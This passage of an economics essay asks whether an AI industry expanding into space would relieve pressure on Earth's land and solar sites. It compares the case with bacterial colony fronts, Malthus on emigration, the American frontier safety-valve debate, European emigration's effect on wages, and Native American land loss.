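A bacterial colony is a closer match to Hanson's burnt-over region. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2007), Hallatschek and colleagues mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of their fluorescence and put a drop of the mixture on a plate of nutrient jelly. As the colony spread, it separated into wedges of a single colour. Only a few cells at the edge had descendants farther out, and their colour was a matter of chance. Cells in the interior ran short of food and mostly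 stopped dividing, so the wedges stayed as they were.

This is much like Hanson's prediction that a region's character will depend on who happened to be at the front when it passed. The examples also suggest that a front leaves exhausted ground behind it when the food there doesn't renew. The jelly holds a fixed stock of food, so once the cells at the edge have eaten it, their neighbours have little left to grow on. Toads eat insects, which breed again, so later toads can live where earlier ones fed.

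Sunlight is Earth's most important resource for an AI industry. Racers could take the richest ores with them, or warm the planet by 12 degrees before they left, but they couldn't use up next year's sunlight. Unless they took Earth itself apart, the solar sites they abandoned would be as sunny as before, and some might still have usable panels and power lines. An AI firm that wanted to stay would find these sites very attractive.

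### How soon Earth would fill again

How long the relief lasted would depend on how quickly the AIs that stayed could multiply. Suppose AI industry had filled all the sites open to it on Earth, and then most of it left, hardware included. The table shows how long the rest would take to grow back to the original size. For comparison, the last column uses a human population growing by 2% a year, which doubles about every 35 years.

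| Share that stays | Years to refill if it doubles every year | Years to refill if it doubles every 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 120 |
| 1% | 7 | 230 |
| One thousandth | 10 | 350 |
| One billionth | 30 | 1,050 |

If people left and the population grew back at a human pace, those who stayed could enjoy cheap land for generations. With AIs, moving 99% of the industry off Earth would relieve the pressure for only about seven years. Even that assumes the hardware leaves too, since AIs that travelled by radio would leave their originals running on Earth.

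The stayers might grow more slowly than this, for example because they lacked chip factories or because the leavers had taken the best machines. If they doubled every five years instead of every year, 1% of the industry would need about 33 years to fill the sites again. This would be a real but temporary benefit to the people alive at the time.

There is some reason to hope that the AIs most eager to expand would be the ones to leave, but an AI with no wish to visit another star may still want every solar site on Earth. As the interior filled, competition there would shift toward making better use of existing sites, as Moravec expected in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. On Earth, that could mean fitting more AI workers onto each site and outbidding less intensive users, including farmers and householders.

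Hanson's point about defence is less reassuring for people on Earth than it might seem. A commenter in *Here are two other potentially serious failures of strategy stealing* puts the chance that space favours defenders in most respects at perhaps 80%. That advantage would help a star system against invaders who had to cross light-years to reach it, but AIs that stayed on Earth would have no such distance to cross to reach the people whose land they wanted.

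How people could use the quiet years would depend on whether AI firms had leased or bought the land. Owners who had leased out their sites could get them back when the tenants left, and could turn them into farms or parks rather than lease them again. Those who had sold would have to buy the land back before the remaining firms grew enough to outbid them.

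## What emigration and the American frontier did for those who stayed

In the century before 1913, about 50 million people left Europe, 46 million of them for the New World. Economists have estimated how this emigration affected wages and rents in the countries they left. On the whole, workers who stayed behind gained and landowners lost.

### Malthus on emigration

In his 1798 essay, Malthus set emigration aside by treating the whole Earth as one country. He gave emigration a chapter in a later edition, where he called it "a slight palliative".

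One reason was that new colonies were expensive and deadly. An early English settlement in Virginia shrank from 500 people to 60 in six months. France landed 12,000 men in Guiana in the rainy season, and all but about 2,000 died. People poor enough to need a new country couldn't pay for the voyage or for food until the first good harvest, so a government, a company or a rich adventurer had to. Many who could have gone didn't want to leave their families or didn't trust an agent's promises about wages overseas.

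Malthus then imagined that Britain suddenly gained a tract of rich land as large as itself and let it out in small farms. He thought ordinary people's lives would improve at once and the rich would complain about the price of labour. But such relief "must be of short duration". Europe outside Russia had about 100 million people. By the ratios he used for Britain, unchecked growth would make that 1,600 million within a century, while farms at home could feed at most 500 million. The other 1,100 million would have to leave. Together with the natural increase of the colonies, these emigrants would number more than twice the supposed population of the world.

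Malthus concluded that people still saw emigration as a cure for overpopulation only because nobody had tried it on a large enough scale to see it fail. He did favour it as a "partial and temporary expedient". Britain needed it in 1816 and 1817, he wrote, because years of fast population growth had left more workers than employers wanted.

Europe's population grew much more slowly than in Malthus's example, from about 192 million in 1800 to 423 million in 1900. The number of people who left for the New World equaled about a fifth of that increase, so emigration gave more lasting relief than he expected.

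Firms could use emigration for AIs as fully as Malthus imagined, because AIs have no parents or native soil to leave and their owners would pay for the move. Doubling the available land would have given his Britons room for 25 years of growth, but an AI industry that doubled annually would fill the added space in one year.

### The American safety valve

In 1890 the US Census Office announced that the frontier no longer existed. It had defined the frontier as a roughly continuous area with fewer than six people per square mile. Three years later the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* that free land and westward settlement explained how the country had developed.

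His argument became closely linked with the safety-valve thesis, which holds that open land elsewhere relieves poverty and conflict at home by drawing people away. If discontented workers in eastern cities could leave to farm in the West, employers would have to pay the remaining workers more. The thesis influenced politics long after the open land was gone. *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) lists President Franklin D. Roosevelt among the politicians who cited the loss of the safety valve as a reason for economic legislation.

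By then historians were testing whether the valve had ever worked. *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* (Ferrie, 1997) describes their attempts. In the 1930s Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison searched western newspapers for the names of migrants from a few New England cities. They concluded that urban labourers made up too small a part of the westward movement to detect. Other critics explained that few labourers went because they had to save for the journey and the cost of setting up a farm, and might not know how to run one.

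In 1945 the historian Fred Shannon published what he called a post-mortem on the theory. He estimated that at least twenty farmers had moved to town for every industrial worker who moved to the land, which would mean that the cities had been a safety valve for the countryside.

The evidence against the thesis had weaknesses too. Some of it came from newspapers, which rarely mentioned labourers. The economist Richard Steckel later traced households from one census to another and found that only 9.5% of migrants to the frontier came from outside rural areas. But young men are the most likely to move, and under 4% of the men in his sample were younger than 25, compared with 47% of free men and boys aged 10 to 65.

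Ferrie corrected for this by searching for men from the 1850 census in 1860, and found 4,938 of them. He counted everything west of 90 degrees longitude, which runs close to Memphis, as frontier. About 8% of the men who started east of the line had moved west of it by 1860. Men from towns and cities made up 33% of the sample but only 24% of those who moved to the frontier, which supports the critics. But unskilled labourers from places with at least 10,000 people were slightly more likely to go than craftsmen and office workers from the countryside.

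This is weak support for Turner, because it depends on just 24 labourers and the difference disappears in a fuller model that accounts for how much each man stood to gain by moving. Ferrie calls his results too weak to overturn a century of scholarship. He has better evidence that the frontier helped those who reached it in the 1850s. Their property wealth grew about 45% more than that of similar men who stayed.

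Another version of the thesis holds even if no city workers went west. Around 1960 several economists pointed out that a farmer's son who went to Iowa was one fewer man looking for work in a Boston mill. His wheat also made the mill workers' bread cheaper. Unless eastern and western markets were completely separate, western settlement must have kept eastern wages higher than they would otherwise have been. Ferrie says this view has largely won the debate, but it establishes only the direction of the effect, and the effect could have been small.

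Immigration probably reduced the frontier's benefit to eastern workers. High American wages attracted Europeans, who competed for jobs in eastern cities that westward migrants might otherwise have taken. In 1911 a federal commission concluded that immigration contributed to low wages and poor working conditions. Eastern workers shared the benefits of western land with Europeans, which may be one reason historians have struggled to find those benefits in eastern cities.

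### What emigration did for wages in Europe

The effect is clearer in the countries the migrants left, because some of them lost a large part of their workforce and few people arrived to replace it. In the early 1880s the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that emigration would solve poverty on Sweden's farms, which had too many labourers for too little land. In 1954 an Irish government commission concluded that a century of emigration had "reduced the pressure of population on resources" and helped to raise income per head.

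Taylor and Williamson (1994), in *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration*, tried to measure such effects in 17 countries between 1870 and 1910. They worked out how many workers each country would have had in 1910 if nobody had moved. Because official records missed many people who came home, they first reduced the migration figures by a tenth. They then estimated the effect on wages from

change in wage = change in number of workers ÷ elasticity of labour demand

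where both changes are percentages, and the elasticity is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want when wages rise by 1%. If employers want 2% fewer workers for each 1% rise in pay, the elasticity is −2. A country that loses 10% of its workers then sees wages rise by 5%.

In the version they published in 1997, emigration raised real wages in 1910 by about 32% in Ireland and 28% in Italy, but by under 10% in Sweden, which lost a smaller share of its workers. Wage inequality among the 17 countries fell by 28% over the period, and they found that migration could explain a very large share of that fall.

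Taylor and Williamson acknowledge that these figures may be too high because the method holds technology, prices and investment constant. Some European capital followed the migrants overseas. If the migrants had stayed, investors might have built more factories in Ireland and Italy to employ them, and their presence would have lowered wages less than the figures imply. It is much more certain that emigration helped those who stayed. The economic historians Gomellini and Ó Gráda write that the benefit to those left behind in Italy and Ireland "is hardly in doubt".

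For generations, births in Ireland did not make up for emigration. The population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 4.4 million in 1911. The famine of the 1840s killed about a million people, and emigration accounts for most of the remaining loss. Many of those who stayed married late or never, and many of their children also emigrated.

### Cheap grain and falling rents

Europeans also benefited from land overseas without moving there. A British worker who bought American flour was in effect using American land. British farmers had to match American prices, so by Ricardo's reasoning, the rent of an English wheat field now depended on how much more it cost to grow wheat on the prairie and ship it to Liverpool than to grow it in that field.

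*From Malthus to Ohlin* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 2002) compares English farm wages with land rents from 1500 to 1936. Wages fell relative to rents for about 350 years. Population growth explains roughly three-quarters of the fall up to 1750, much as Malthus would have expected. Then the trend reversed, and by 1936 the ratio of wages to rents was about four and a half times its 1840 level.

To find out why, they used statistical models to estimate what would have happened if trade in food and materials had not grown, or if industry had not improved further. More productive industry draws workers off the land, which raises wages relative to rents.

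| Scenario | Change in English wages relative to land rents, 1840–1936 |
|---|---|
| What happened | +354% |
| Farm prices change as they would have without the growth in trade | +59% |
| Industrial productivity stays at its 1840 level | +29% |
| Both of these | −55% |

Trade and industry therefore mattered about equally. Without either, population growth would have kept enriching landlords at the expense of workers.

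Europeans had known about the Americas since 1492, yet wages in England kept falling relative to rents until about 1850. America's abundant good land did very little for English tenants until ships could carry its crops across the Atlantic cheaply. Between 1800 and 1840, wheat cost on average about twice as much in Britain as in the United States. By 1914 the difference had almost disappeared, because steamships had cut freight costs and Britain had opened its markets. The resources of space could likewise be of little help to people on Earth while launches and off-world factories remain expensive.

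Trade had opposite effects on the two sides of the Atlantic. In *Factor Price Convergence in the Late Nineteenth Century*, O'Rourke, Taylor and Williamson (1996) found that wages "boomed" relative to rents in the Old World and "collapsed" in the New. Williamson found that wages also fell relative to rents in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America until the First World War, and he suspected that falling transport costs were the main reason.

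Economists disagree about how much trade narrowed the economic gaps between countries. O'Rourke and Williamson (1992), in *Were Heckscher and Ohlin Right?*, attribute at least half of the convergence between British and American wages to converging prices of goods. Taylor (1996), in *Sources of Convergence in the Late Nineteenth Century*, attributes the convergence of output per worker to changes in each country's supply of labour and capital, with little role for trade. Both findings could be right, because cheap grain can move income from landlords to workers without much change in how much each worker produces.

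European landowners fought to keep cheap grain out. Until 1828 Britain banned imports whenever the domestic price fell below a set level, and continental governments later protected their farmers with tariffs. Cheap computing from space would divide people on Earth in a similar way, and owners of good solar sites might ask their governments to tax or restrict it.

Trade with space could also make some of Earth's resources more expensive. In the nineteenth century, land rents rose relative to wages in the countries that exported crops. Copper is rare throughout the solar system, as Bardi noted, and an off-world industry with abundant energy might buy a lot of it from Earth. Owners of copper mines would then gain, as Argentine ranchers did, while everyone else on Earth would pay more for wiring.

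### Why AIs might leave no gap

When a Swedish farmhand emigrated to Minnesota, Sweden had one fewer farmhand until a child grew up to replace him. But when an AI is sent to the Moon by radio, the original keeps running on Earth. The number of workers on Earth therefore stays the same and, by Taylor and Williamson's formula, so does the wage.

Even if a tenth of the AI workers left and took their computers with them, an AI population that doubled every year could replace them in eight weeks. Boston may be a better guide to this than Ireland, because newcomers kept arriving in Boston to fill the jobs that others had left.

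AIs that moved to space could also keep competing for work on Earth. An Irish labourer in Chicago couldn't undercut the men digging ditches in Cork, but an AI in orbit could do the accounts for a firm in Cork. Moving AIs off the planet might therefore free power and building sites without bringing human workers higher wages, the main benefit of emigration for those who stayed in Ireland and Italy.

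Relief through trade applies better to AI than relief through emigration, since it doesn't require anyone to leave. If orbital computing became cheaper than computing on the ground, it would take customers from data centres on Earth even if firms kept making more copies of their AIs. Similarly, English wages rose relative to rents after 1850 even though the population was still growing. But the population of England and Wales grew only about two and a half times between 1841 and 1931, which gave farmers overseas time to plough more land. If demand for computing doubled every year, suppliers in orbit would have to double their capacity every year just to keep their share.

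### The people already on the frontier

Turner called the western land free and placed the frontier "between savagery and civilization". He wrote that most nations had expanded by conquering "other growing peoples", but he treated the United States as a different case. Native Americans already lived on that land, and the settlers whose departure may have helped workers in Boston and Cork took it from them.

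Malthus had been more candid about earlier frontiers. After reading accounts of the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, he judged that the people the Spanish destroyed were superior to them "in moral worth as well as numbers".

The American government ratified more than 350 treaties with Native nations and broke many of them as settlers demanded more land. In the 1830s it forced about 16,000 Cherokees to move west of the Mississippi, and perhaps 4,000 of them died. Much of the later loss happened through legal sales. An act of 1887 allowed the government to divide reservations into private plots and sell the remaining land to settlers. Many Native owners then sold their plots or lost them because they couldn't pay the taxes. By 1934 Native Americans held 48 million acres, down from 138 million in 1887.

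As far as anyone knows, nobody lives elsewhere in the solar system, so off-world industry wouldn't have to displace anyone there. In this respect space would be a much better safety valve than America was. But Earth would then be the only place where people already held land that a fast-growing AI industry could use.

It isn't clear whether people on Earth would be more like the Europeans who stayed or like Native Americans. They resemble the Europeans because the expansion would start from their own countries, where they own the firms, vote and can go to court. If they kept those powers, space might affect them mainly through prices, as American wheat affected the English. English landlords lost income to foreign grain, but they kept their titles to the land. People would be more like Native Americans if AI industry outgrew the governments that protected them, because they would then be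 a small, slow-growing population on land that a stronger one wanted.

People could also start on one side and end up on the other. In 1790 the United States had about 4 million people, and some Native nations were still strong enough to defeat its armies. By 1890 it had 63 million, and the census counted about 250,000 Native Americans. The US population had doubled four times in a century, the rate Malthus took from the same country. An industry that doubled every year would grow as much in four years. Most Native Americans had no vote in the government that was supposed to keep its treaties with them. Congress didn't make all of them citizens until 1924, after they had lost most of their land.
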